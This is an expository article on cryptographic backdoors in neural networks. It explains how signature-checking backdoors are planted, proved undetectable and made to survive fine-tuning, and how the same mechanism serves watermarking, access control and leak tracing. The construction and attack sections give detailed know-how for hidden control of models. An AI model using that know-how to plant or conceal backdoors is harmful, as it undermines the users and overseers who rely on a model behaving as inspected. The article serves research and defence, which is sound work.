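# Cryptographic backdoors put to protective use: watermarking neural networks, authenticating their users and tracing leaked copies

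## Signatures, backdoors and the ways a model can be stolen

A cryptographic backdoor is a hidden mechanism in a neural network that changes the network's output when an input carries a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) described the mechanism as an attack by which a company that trains a model for a client could keep a private way of controlling its answers after delivery. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) showed how a model's owner can use the same mechanism to prove that a model is theirs, to give correct answers only to authorized users, and to find out which customer leaked a copy.

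Owners want such tools because a model is expensive to train, requiring data, expertise and a great deal of computing, but the result is a file of numbers that is easy to copy. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) worried that a customer who buys a network might distribute it beyond the terms of the license or resell it. An owner can't rely on matching a fingerprint of the original numbers to a suspect's file, because a thief can train the network a little further, which changes the numbers but leaves the accuracy about the same.

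### Three situations

Suppose a thief copies a model, using malware or an insider's help, and opens a rival service that does the same job about as well. The owner suspects the theft but cannot see the rival's files. The owner can only query the service, like any other customer, and look for something in the answers that no independently built model would produce.

An owner can lose money on a model even if nobody steals the file. If the owner keeps the model on their own servers and sells access to it, people who have not paid may find a way to send it queries. With enough answers, an outsider can also train a close imitation of the model, an attack researchers call model extraction. The owner therefore has reason to care who is sending the queries.

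A leak by a licensed customer raises a different problem. The owner has legitimately given copies to many customers, and one of them passes a copy on, deliberately or through carelessness. Even if nobody disputes who made the model, the owner wants to know which customer's copy leaked. A mark common to all the copies cannot identify that customer, so each copy has to differ from the others in some way that the owner can test.

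### Classifiers and trained backdoors

The simplest setting is a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits takes a small grayscale image and returns ten scores, one for each digit. The scores are positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. If the score for 3 is 0.90 and the score for 8 is 0.06, the answer is 3, and swapping the two scores changes it to 8. A component that receives the network's scores can therefore change the answer by rearranging them, without changing what the network has learned.

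A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Anyone who controls the examples can also train the network to have additional behaviors.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor triggered by a single bright pixel. They chose a pixel in the bottom right corner of the digit images, which is always dark in genuine ones. They picked some of the training images at random, added copies with the pixel lit and a false label attached, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. On ordinary digits, the retrained network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, so a buyer who tests such a network on ordinary images will find nothing wrong with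 it. When the pixel was lit, the network failed to give the attackers' chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack worked for all 90 combinations of true and false digit.

The same trick worked on traffic signs. A yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made a backdoored network label more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network made the same mistake when the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it.

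A backdoor of this kind is a trained trigger, which the network learns from examples and which involves no signature check. It is therefore easy to plant in almost any network, but the pattern is its only secret. Anyone who sees one marked image and guesses what the bright pixel does can trigger the backdoor by brightening the same pixel in another image. The pattern also leaves traces inside the network. In the first layer of their digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found filters devoted to detecting the trigger. Further training can also weaken the backdoor. When they retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on marked ones, so the backdoor still reduced accuracy, though far less than before.

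Gu and colleagues also sketched a tidier design, in which one network would classify the image, another would look for the trigger, and a final layer would choose between their outputs. They could not use it because the buyer in their scenario dictates the network's architecture, which prevents an attacker from adding a second component. The signature-based backdoor has much the same layout, with a signature check in place of the trigger detector.

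### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- **Generate keys.** Gen produces a matched pair: a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk.
- **Sign.** Sign takes sk and a message m, and produces a signature σ.
- **Verify.** Verify takes vk, m and σ, and either accepts or rejects.

Unlike a signature in ink, σ depends on the message, so nobody can reuse it on a different document. Signing requires the secret key, but anyone can check a signature with vk, which the owner can publish without giving others the power to sign. One current scheme is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out in its *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024). Cryptographers expect it to withstand even a large quantum computer. ML-DSA derives from Dilithium, which Ngo and colleagues use in their protective experiments.

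The most important security property here is strong unforgeability, which cryptographers define through a game. An adversary receives the verification key and may ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures. The adversary wins by producing a message and a signature that Verify accepts, unless the signer supplied that exact pair. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient adversary wins with more than negligible probability. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a number that sets the level of security (roughly, the length of the keys). "Negligible" means the chance of winning eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p as n grows.

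A signature scheme is unforgeable if an adversary cannot sign a new message, and strongly unforgeable if they also cannot produce a second valid signature on an old one. The difference matters here because a backdoored input contains both a message and its signature. An outsider who could change an old signature into another valid one would have a new working input without signing a new message.

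According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the first signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security dates from 1988, and Shafi Goldwasser was one of its three inventors. Later work showed that a strongly unforgeable scheme can be built from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do, as does every guarantee discussed below.

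The definition does not rule out copying a valid message-signature pair and presenting it again. It also does not tie a key to a person, so the verifier needs a separate reason, such as a certificate, to believe that a verification key belongs to the person who claims it (Connolly 2026, *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*). This matters in a dispute over who owns a model, because anyone can generate a key pair in a moment.

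### Keyed hashes

The protective schemes also use a simpler tool. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the computation, so that nobody without the key can predict the result. The usual construction is HMAC, which Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, specify as

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)).

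Here H is an ordinary hash function, M is the message and K₀ is the secret key K, adjusted to a standard length. The constants opad and ipad are fixed and public, ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The computation hashes the message together with one altered copy of the key, then hashes the result together with a second altered copy. The same key and message always give the same value, but the values look random to anyone without the key. A keyed hash is therefore a convenient way to assign labels that seem arbitrary to everyone except the key's owner, who can recompute them at any time.

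A keyed hash can also authenticate a message, but checking it means recomputing it with the secret key, so anyone who can check a value can also forge one. Sönmez Turan and Brandão note that the assurance therefore does not carry over to third parties. A judge shown a message and its keyed hash cannot tell whether the sender or the receiver computed it. If a check built into a neural network relied on a keyed hash, every copy of the model would contain the secret key, and anyone who opened the file could read it. A signature check would put only the public key in the model, but signatures are larger. An HMAC value computed with the common hash function SHA-256 takes up 32 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420.

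### Who can see what

Whether a mechanism in a model stays hidden depends on what the other side can examine. Someone with black-box access can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Someone with white-box access has the model's full description, including its architecture and weights. Goldwasser and colleagues use these terms for the access of the person trying to detect a backdoor, whereas much of the earlier literature used them for the attacker's access.

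Michael Kim, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the signature check could be a separate piece of code added to the network, perhaps a few lines of Python. No feasible number of queries would expose the check, but someone who opened the file might spot it at once.

A person who uses a paid service without paying has black-box access, because the model never leaves the owner's servers. A thief who has copied the file has white-box access, and so does a customer who received a copy under license, unless something prevents them from opening it. Ngo and colleagues prove their results only for adversaries with black-box access, and they list that requirement among the limitations of their work. The assumption fits the nonpaying user well, but it is the weakest point of the whole approach when the adversary is a thief or a customer who leaks their copy.

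### What a proof by reduction gives

The guarantees in this field come from proofs by reduction. Such a proof shows how to convert any successful attack on a scheme into a successful attack on something cryptographers already have good reason to trust, in this case the signature.

If the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, seeing working backdoored inputs does not help anyone make a new one. The core of the argument, given by Goldwasser and colleagues, is that a forger could use any adversary who managed this to forge signatures. The forger, who has the verification key, asks the signer for signatures on various messages and uses them to build the backdoored inputs that the adversary wants to see. When the adversary returns a new input that sets off the signature check, the forger splits it into its message and its signature. The pair passes verification and the signer never supplied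 it, so it is a forgery. The forger succeeds with the same probability as the adversary, so strong unforgeability rules out both.

Most earlier work on backdoors had no such reduction. Researchers would propose a way to hide a backdoor, others would find a way to detect it, and the first group would try again. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine, "It reminds me of the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography." A reduction ends that cycle because it covers every efficient adversary, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet.

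The reduction, however, covers only adversaries who stay within the stated model. It does not cover a thief who finds and deletes the signature check in the file, steals the signing key or trains an imitation from the model's answers, because none of these attacks involves forging a signature. The standard analysis of signature schemes has the same limit. Connolly writes that it assumes the adversary has only the public key, messages and signatures, so it does not cover an attacker who can time the signing device or measure its power consumption.

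### From attack to protection, 2017 to 2025

Some early methods for watermarking neural networks planted the mark by adding a term to the training objective. The owner could use the verification key only once, because anyone who learned it could remove the mark. *BadNets* presented trained triggers as a threat in 2017, and in 2018 Adi and colleagues proposed using this kind of backdoor as a watermark. The owner trains the network to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs, and later points to those answers as evidence of ownership.

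In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the learned pattern with a signature check. They meant it as a warning, and gave the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a dishonest provider. The provider can then sell applicants a small change to their paperwork that guarantees approval. The work included proofs but no experiments.

In 2025, Ngo and colleagues built the mechanism for image classifiers, both as an attack and as a protection. They adapted it to the three situations described above, arguing that a check only the holder of a secret key can pass is as useful to an honest owner as to a dishonest trainer.

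## How a signature check is built into a classifier

A classifier with a cryptographic backdoor consists of the ordinary classifier, a check that runs beside it on the same input, and a selector. The selector returns the classifier's answer unless the check passes, in which case it returns the answer requested by the person who prepared the input. Goldwasser and colleagues first built the mechanism with a simple checksum, which outsiders can copy, and then replaced the checksum with a digital signature. Either version can be added to any trained classifier without the training data.

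### A checksum that outsiders can copy

Take a classifier h that reads d numbers and answers yes or no. To add a checksum, the trainer divides the d positions into n groups of roughly equal size, with n much smaller than d, and picks one secret bit at random for each group. The check looks only at signs. It writes 1 for every number that is zero or positive and 0 for every negative number. It then computes the parity of each group, which is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. Writing pᵢ(x) for the parity of group i and vᵢ for its secret bit, the checksum is

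c(x) = 1 if pᵢ(x) = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n, and c(x) = 0 otherwise.

An ordinary input almost never passes. Each parity matches a randomly chosen bit with probability 1/2, so all n of them match with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest 2,048 as a typical value of n, which makes an accidental pass too unlikely to worry about.

But someone who knows the secret bits can make any input pass with a few small changes. Flipping the sign of one number in a group flips that group's parity, so n flips are always enough. The trainer also reserves one position, x_out, whose sign determines which answer the selector returns. Setting it may take one more flip, for a total of at most n + 1. Flipping a sign doesn't change a number's size, so if the inputs lie in a limited range, no number moves very far.

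For example, suppose nine numbers are split into three groups of three, with secret bits 1, 0, 1, and the signs of an input are 110, 010, 111. The parities are 0, 1, 1, so the first two groups don't match their secret bits, and flipping one sign in each corrects them. Suppose also that x_out is the last of the nine numbers and the sender wants its sign to be 0 instead of 1. Flipping it makes the third group's parity wrong, so the sender flips another sign in that group to correct it. This makes four changes in total, which is n + 1 for n = 3 groups.

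The selector outputs h(x) when c(x) = 0 and the sign of x_out when c(x) = 1. A neural network can carry out all these steps because its neurons can act as logic gates. The simplest kind of neuron, a perceptron, outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs of 0 or 1 and weights of 1, it computes AND if the threshold is 2 and OR if the threshold is 1. Networks of perceptrons can compute any logical circuit, so the check and the selector can be built into the same network as the classifier.

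The secret bits are part of that network, and anyone who opens the file can read them. An outsider who knows the groups can also get them from a single backdoored input, because its parities are the secret bits. An outsider who does not know the groups can still make a new pattern of signs that passes, by combining three backdoored inputs and writing 1 at each position where an odd number of the three have a 1. The new parity in every group is vᵢ ⊕ vᵢ ⊕ vᵢ = vᵢ, as the check requires.

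If a classifier checks its input for a fixed secret, anyone who learns the secret can use it on every other input. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, give the example of a model that checks the lowest-order bits of its input for a password. The password appears in the model's description.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

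A signature check avoids this problem because the model contains only the verification key. For their proof, Goldwasser and colleagues treat an input as a string of d zeros and ones and cut it into three pieces, (w, y, σ). The last piece, σ, has room for an n-bit signature. The piece y is a single bit that encodes the wanted answer, and w is everything else. The original model h gives a number between −1 and 1, whose sign is the predicted class. The backdoored model h̃ is

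h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts,

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

A valid signature with y = 0 therefore produces the answer +1, and one with y = 1 produces −1. The last bits of an ordinary input are just data and do not form a valid signature, so the model passes the whole input to h.

The backdoor consists of two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces the normal training procedure. It trains h, generates a key pair, adds the verifier containing vk, and outputs h̃ together with a secret backdoor key, which here is the signing key sk. Activate takes an input, a desired answer y and the backdoor key. It keeps w, computes σ = Sign(sk, w‖y), and outputs x′ = (w, y, σ).

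Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of algorithms a γ-backdoor if Activate moves an input by at most a distance γ and the model gives the changed input the opposite answer. If the model outputs a number, that number must be within β of the requested value. The signature version changes at most n + 1 bits, a Euclidean distance of at most √(n + 1). The model then outputs exactly the requested value, so β is 0.

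The signature has to cover both w and y. If it covered only w, anyone holding one backdoored input could flip y to get the opposite answer, and if it covered only y, they could copy the signature into a different input. Because it covers both, changing even one bit of a backdoored input requires producing a new valid pair.

An activated backdoor does not have to return the same answer every time. In the design by Kalavasis and colleagues, a successful check switches control to a second circuit, which could be an entire other model. The input must also contain a secret seed, which helps to hide the backdoor. They point out that the seed alone could be copied, like a password, so they add the signature to prevent this.

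Verifiers were first added to classifiers as a defense, before the 2022 attack. Goldwasser and colleagues credit the idea to Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who in 2020 described classifiers whose legitimate inputs come with a signature. The classifier checks the signature, so nobody with limited computing power can find a small alteration that fools it. Goldwasser's group used the same components in their attack to let one person make such alterations.

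### Why the trainer has to wire the check in

Labelled examples can teach a network to recognize a bright pixel, but they cannot replace the extra circuitry for checking signatures if the rule for validity is hard to learn. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if no efficient method can learn a rule, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels. Suppose a training procedure takes labelled examples of a rule and produces a network whose backdoor fires when the rule holds and, with few errors, only then. Anyone can then predict whether the rule holds for a new input by running the procedure, giving the input to the resulting network and seeing whether the backdoor fires. The training procedure is therefore itself a method for learning the rule, with the same error rate.

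If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, an outsider with as many examples as the trainer used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Kaneko compared two rules of the same form, each with a secret key, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success in planting the backdoor and the defender's success in reconstructing the rule rose together. When the key was random enough that recovering the rule amounted to a standard hard problem in cryptography, both success rates stayed at chance.

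The theorem applies only when the network gets its information about the rule from the labels, so it does not cover a trainer who writes the verifier directly into the network. Writing it in directly is also easier, since the trainer already has the verification key and gains nothing by having the network infer it.

The signature check need not make the network much deeper. Any signature scheme can be adapted so that the signature includes a record of every step of its own verification. The verifier then only has to check in parallel that each small step follows from the previous ones, and take the AND of the results. Adding such a verifier to a network with d layers gives a network with max(c, d) layers, where c is a constant. However, the signature is longer, so more bits must be altered in each backdoored input.

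Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a verifier that looks more like an ordinary network. It uses a signature scheme based on lattices, in which a signature σ on a message m is a string of bits satisfying

m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q) for i = 1, …, n.

The matrices Aᵢ and the numbers yᵢ are part of the verification key (these yᵢ have nothing to do with the answer bit y). Finding a string of bits that solves all the equations is hard without the signing key, and even an approximate solution is out of reach. Four layers are enough to check one:

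1. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. For each equation, the second takes a weighted sum of the products, subtracts yᵢ to get a number z, and computes sin(πz/q), which is close to zero exactly when z is close to a multiple of q.
3. The third outputs 1 for each value close enough to zero and 0 for the rest.
4. The fourth outputs 1 only if all of its inputs are 1.

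The trainer can add this verifier alongside a network of at least four layers without making the network deeper. But the verifier uses the sine function, which is unusual in a classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that an inspector would overlook the verifier.

### Undetectability

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable concerns an algorithm A that may send inputs to a model and must then guess whether the model is clean. A backdoor has black-box undetectability if, for every efficient A,

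|Pr[A says "backdoored" after querying h] − Pr[A says "backdoored" after querying h̃]|

is negligible. The probabilities take into account the randomness of training and key generation as well as A's own random choices.

The formula above implies that h and h̃ give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. As long as A never submits a valid signature, it gets the same answers from both models and has no basis for its guess. Its advantage is therefore at most the probability that one of its queries contains a valid signature.

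If that chance were more than negligible, someone could use A to forge signatures. The forger receives a verification key, trains a classifier, attaches a verifier with that key and lets A query the combined classifier. Before answering each query, the forger runs Verify on it. The first query that passes contains a forgery, a valid signature that the real signer never produced. Strong unforgeability rules this out, so A's advantage must be negligible.

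The forger in this argument knows the verification key and the entire classifier, so the argument still holds if the forger gives A both. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore obtain a stronger result than black-box undetectability. Even someone who has the full description of h̃, including the verification key, cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from h.

The backdoor therefore has essentially no effect on accuracy. If ordinary data contained valid signatures with more than negligible probability, anyone could efficiently find inputs on which the models differ by sampling that data, but no efficient method of finding such inputs exists. A client who tests the model on held-out data will measure the same accuracy as for the clean model, apart from chance variation between samples.

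Someone who reads the model file may still recognize the verifier, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. The signature construction is not white-box undetectable, because that would require even the descriptions of clean and backdoored models to look alike. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) classes it as undetectable only in the black-box setting and describes the image version by Ngo and colleagues as an extension of it. An inspector who finds the verifier learns that someone can control the model but does not gain that control.

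### Non-replicability

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs does not make it any easier for someone without the key to change an input slightly and alter the model's answer. They do not require that such changes be impossible without the key, because most neural networks would fail that test even without a backdoor. These networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them, and finding these often requires no secret.

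The definition of non-replicability compares two adversaries. The real adversary has the model h̃ and can query Activate for backdoored versions of inputs, choosing each input after seeing the earlier results. The ideal adversary has only h̃. Each must produce a pair of inputs (x\*, x̃\*) that are within distance γ of each other and that h̃ classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient real adversary there is an efficient ideal adversary whose chance of success is at most negligibly lower.

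The real adversary may not use an input received from Activate as x̃\*. Without that rule, they could ask for the backdoored version x̃₁ of some input x₁, pick another ordinary input close to x̃₁, and present the two as a new pair. The definition as worded still lets an adversary submit a received pair in reverse order, with the backdoored input first and the original second. It has to rule this out too, and the proof below works if neither x\* nor x̃\* may be an input that Activate returned.

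The proof first shows that the pair contains no valid signature. The adversary did not receive x\* or x̃\* from Activate, so a valid signature in either would be a forgery.

The second step turns the real adversary into an ideal one. The ideal adversary has h̃ but no access to Activate, so they cannot answer the real adversary's requests under the original key. But they can read the verification key vk in the model and replace it with vk′ from a fresh pair (sk′, vk′). They give the altered model to the real adversary and use sk′ to produce every backdoored input the real adversary requests. The real adversary does not notice the change, because a fresh key pair looks just like the original one.

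The real adversary eventually returns a pair (x\*, x̃\*). By the first step, neither input carries a valid signature under vk′, and neither carries one under the original vk because nobody in this simulation has the matching signing key. The altered model and the original model h̃ therefore pass both inputs to the same classifier h and give the same answers, so a pair that works against the altered model also works against h̃. The ideal adversary thus does as well as the real one, up to a negligible difference, without seeing any input backdoored under the original key.

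How much this matters in practice depends on the classifier. If training has somehow removed every adversarial example from h, only the key holder can find small changes to an input that alter the answer. If h has plenty of adversarial examples, outsiders can still find them, and the proof shows only that backdoored inputs will not help. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) criticize the 2022 work for not establishing how much a person without the key can achieve, which leaves open how much extra power the key gives.

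The criticism is more serious for an attacker than for an owner. An attacker who sells the ability to change a model's answers has little to offer if customers can change them without help. An owner who wants to prove something with the key must do something outsiders cannot, and outsiders cannot produce a valid signature, however easy the classifier is to fool. But the owner's test must check the signature itself, because an adversarial example could also change the answer.

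The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in networks with random features are replicable, because Activate adds the same secret pattern to every input.

### Surviving further training

Someone who receives a model may train it further, to adapt it to their own data or to remove a suspected backdoor. They usually use gradient descent. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's errors, and adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If small changes to a weight don't affect the loss, its gradient is zero and the weight stays the same.

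Goldwasser and colleagues observe that training does not change most natural versions of the verifier. The person doing the training cannot make valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every input in their data. If its last neuron is a threshold gate or a ReLU (a neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative), the verifier's output stays at zero when a weight changes slightly. The gradients for its weights are therefore zero, and training changes only the classifier beside it.

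The argument assumes that the training data contain no backdoored inputs. Someone who had collected a few, perhaps from an earlier demonstration by the key holder, could include them with correct labels. These inputs would activate a final ReLU and make its gradients nonzero, so training could begin to degrade the verifier. A threshold gate in its place would still have zero gradient.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of the loss is zero at the network's current weights. They prove that any network N of depth d can be converted into a network N′ that is persistent for every loss and gives the same answer as N to every input. N′ has depth d + 1 and is about three times as large as N.

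The construction places three copies of N side by side and adds an output neuron that takes their majority vote. If each copy outputs 0 or 1, the neuron adds the votes and outputs 1 when the sum is at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The output neuron's own parameters can also change slightly without affecting the result. Since the copies agree, their votes always sum to 0 or 3, so the threshold could be anywhere between those values. With the threshold at 3/2, the weight on any one vote could fall from 1 almost to −1/2. No small change to a single weight affects the output, so every gradient is zero.

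The theorem gives weak protection against anyone who understands the network. Gradients measure the effect of changing one weight at a time, and the vote gives no protection when changes disturb two copies at once. The proof also covers only losses that depend on the network's answers. Many training recipes add a penalty on the size of the weights, and the gradient of that penalty is not zero. The construction freezes the whole network, including the useful part, so a new holder who tries to adapt the model will find that it learns nothing. Most people would then inspect the network, and they could discard two of the copies and train the third.

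The same person could delete the verifier. Persistence applies only to gradient descent on a network whose structure stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind an unsuspecting user who adjusts the weights without examining them. Ngo and colleagues make a similar assumption when they prove that their watermark survives any modification of the classifier. The verifier is a separate component, so changing the classifier's weights cannot affect it, but the proof holds only if nobody removes or alters the verifier itself.

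### Hiding a signature in a picture

To use the mechanism on images, the sender can store the signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. A digital color image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and each number takes up eight bits. Changing the lowest bit changes the number by 1, which nobody can see. For example, a red value of 200 is 11001000 in binary, so the sender leaves it alone to store a 0 and changes it to 201 to store a 1.

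An image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such numbers, and so has 3,072 lowest bits. A signature from Ed25519, a widely used scheme, is 64 bytes (512 bits) long and fills a sixth of them. A Dilithium2 signature is 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) long and would need more than six of the eight bits in every number, which would ruin the picture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 lowest bits, and the Dilithium2 signature fills about 13% of them.

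In Ngo and colleagues' implementation of the attack, the attacker signs a message consisting of a text of their choice followed by the image's true label. The attacker hides the message in the lowest bits of a small square in the top left corner of the image and puts the signature in a larger square below and to the right, with coordinates from 7 to 25 in the small images and from 7 to 100 in the large ones. When an image arrives, a decoder extracts both and gives them to the verifier. If the signature is valid, the model swaps the classifier's highest score with the score of the class whose number is one less than the label in the message, so an image of class 5 comes out as class 4. An attacker who wants a different answer can put a different label in the message.

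This message does not include the picture, whereas in the formula of Goldwasser and colleagues, w includes everything but the answer bit and the signature. Someone who obtains one backdoored image can therefore copy the lowest bits of all its pixels onto another picture of the same size, without knowing where the message and signature are. The verifier will find the same valid pair and accept it. Ngo and colleagues write that only the holder of the secret key can craft a backdoored image, but the key is needed only for images with a new message. Their attack is therefore replicable in the sense defined above. An attacker could prevent such copying by signing every bit of the image except those that hold the signature.

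### The attack on ResNet-18

Ngo and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, using two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They resized the ImageNet images to 224 by 224 pixels before hiding anything in them. They measured the accuracy of a clean model and the backdoored model on backdoored images, then tested the backdoored model again with the message and signature at the wrong pixels.

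| Images | Signature scheme | Clean model | Backdoored model, wrong pixels | Backdoored model, right pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The hidden bits barely affect the clean model's accuracy, which was 92.26% on the original CIFAR-10 images and almost the same on the altered ones. With the signature in the right place, the backdoored model misclassified all but about 1% of the images. The swap should make every answer wrong, which suggests that the check failed to fire on those few images. Moving the data by even one pixel turned the attack off completely, because the decoder then reads a different string of bits and the verifier rejects it.

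These figures show that the components work together on real images. Nobody in the experiment tried to forge a signature, so only the proofs support the claim that the backdoor is hard to forge. The experiment also assumes that the attacker can submit raw image files, since a service that resizes or compresses images after they arrive would scramble the lowest bits.

The main practical drawback was speed. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature from the image took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify it. The ratio was smaller for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which take longer to classify an image. Ngo and colleagues suggest extracting the bits in parallel or using a more efficient way of hiding them.

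## Proving ownership with signed trigger inputs

An owner can test a suspected copy of a model with a trigger set, a list of inputs with deliberately odd labels, by counting how many of the model's answers match the labels. An independently built model should match only by luck. The count alone will not convince a judge, because anyone can query a model, write down its answers and present them as a trigger set. The claimant also has to show that they fixed the labels before seeing the model.

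### Sealed trigger sets

Adi and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with commitments. The sender computes c = Com(x, r) from a secret value x and a random string r, and gives c to the recipient. Later the sender reveals x and r, and anyone can check that they match c. A commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about x, and binding if the sender cannot find a different value, with any random string, that also matches c.

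The owner follows four steps:

1. Choose a set of trigger images and give each one a random wrong label.
2. Commit to every image and every label, and publish the commitments.
3. Train the network on the trigger set together with the ordinary data.
4. In a dispute, open the commitments for a judge. The judge confirms that the labels are wrong and that the suspect's model gives nearly all of them.

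Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the commitments on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain, so that nobody can invent a trigger set after seeing a model.

They prove that this is a secure watermark if the commitments are secure and the trained backdoor is strong. A backdoor is strong if removing it without knowing the trigger set, while keeping the model accurate, is not much less work than training a new model.

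One part of the proof concerns a thief who tries to claim the model by opening the owner's published commitments. If this worked, someone could use the thief to break the commitment scheme by slipping a commitment c of unknown content into the published list. The thief would not notice, because c hides its content, and would open it along with the others. The thief would almost certainly reveal a different value from the one originally sealed in c, but the scheme's binding property rules out opening a commitment to a second value.

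Another part of the proof, on removal, replaces the published commitments one by one with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. No replacement noticeably changes the thief's chance of removing the mark, so the published list does not help the thief. If a thief removes the mark anyway, the backdoor was not strong. The proof establishes that publishing the commitments is safe, but it assumes that the backdoor is hard to remove, which only experiments can support.

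The experiments used a trigger set of 100 abstract images with random labels, and every training batch included two of them. The marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100, while unmarked networks matched 7 on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and none on ImageNet. The mark had little effect on ordinary accuracy, which went from 93.42% to 93.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.64% to 66.51% on ImageNet.

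The scheme's main practical weakness is that the owner must reveal the trigger set to prove ownership. Anyone who learns it can retrain the model to remove the mark, so the owner has to trust the judge to keep it secret. An owner can plant several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, but too many would reduce the model's accuracy. Adi and colleagues also sketched a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a verifier that the model contains the mark without revealing the triggers, but they left an efficient version as an open problem. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) credits a system called ZKROWNN with the first complete framework for such proofs. The owner sends only a few kilobytes plus a short proof of fixed size, which anyone can check with a public key.

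### The signed version

Ngo and colleagues keep the trigger set but replace the trained backdoor with a verifier attached to the classifier. Their protocol involves an owner, who alone holds the signing key sk, and an independent auditor, who runs the test. In the experiments, the triggers were 100 random images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, enlarged to the size the classifier expects. The owner prepares each image as follows:

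1. Convert the image into a string of bytes, m.
2. Compute the label as HMAC(sk, m) mod c, where c is the number of classes and HMAC uses SHA-256.
3. Compute the signature σ = Sign(sk, m) with Dilithium2.

The auditor receives the images, labels and signatures, but not the key. When the auditor submits an image with its signature, the model returns the trigger label instead of the classifier's answer. Ngo and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18:

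| Classifier | Accuracy on its normal task | Trigger accuracy, invalid signatures | Trigger accuracy, valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 14% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy on the normal task matches that of the clean models because the owner adds the verifier without retraining the classifier. The perfect trigger scores also follow from the design, since the verifier outputs the label whenever it accepts a signature. These scores show that the software works, but nobody in the experiment tried to forge a signature, remove the verifier or make a false claim.

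### Where the trigger label comes from

Ngo and colleagues describe the source of the label in two ways, and what the model contains differs between them. In their account of the method, the signed message has the form m = t‖y, where y can carry the label. The verifier can check the signature and then read the label from the message, so the model needs to contain only the public verification key vk.

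In Ngo and colleagues' account of the experiment, the message is the image alone and the label comes from the keyed hash. A verifier that has to output this label must compute it or look it up. To compute it, the model must contain the hash key. Ngo and colleagues write sk for both the hash key and the signing key. If the two were the same secret, anyone who opened the model file could sign new triggers. If the hash key were separate, that person could compute the label for any image but could not sign new triggers. If the model instead stored a list of the 100 labels, it would need no secret key, but it would recognize only those 100 images.

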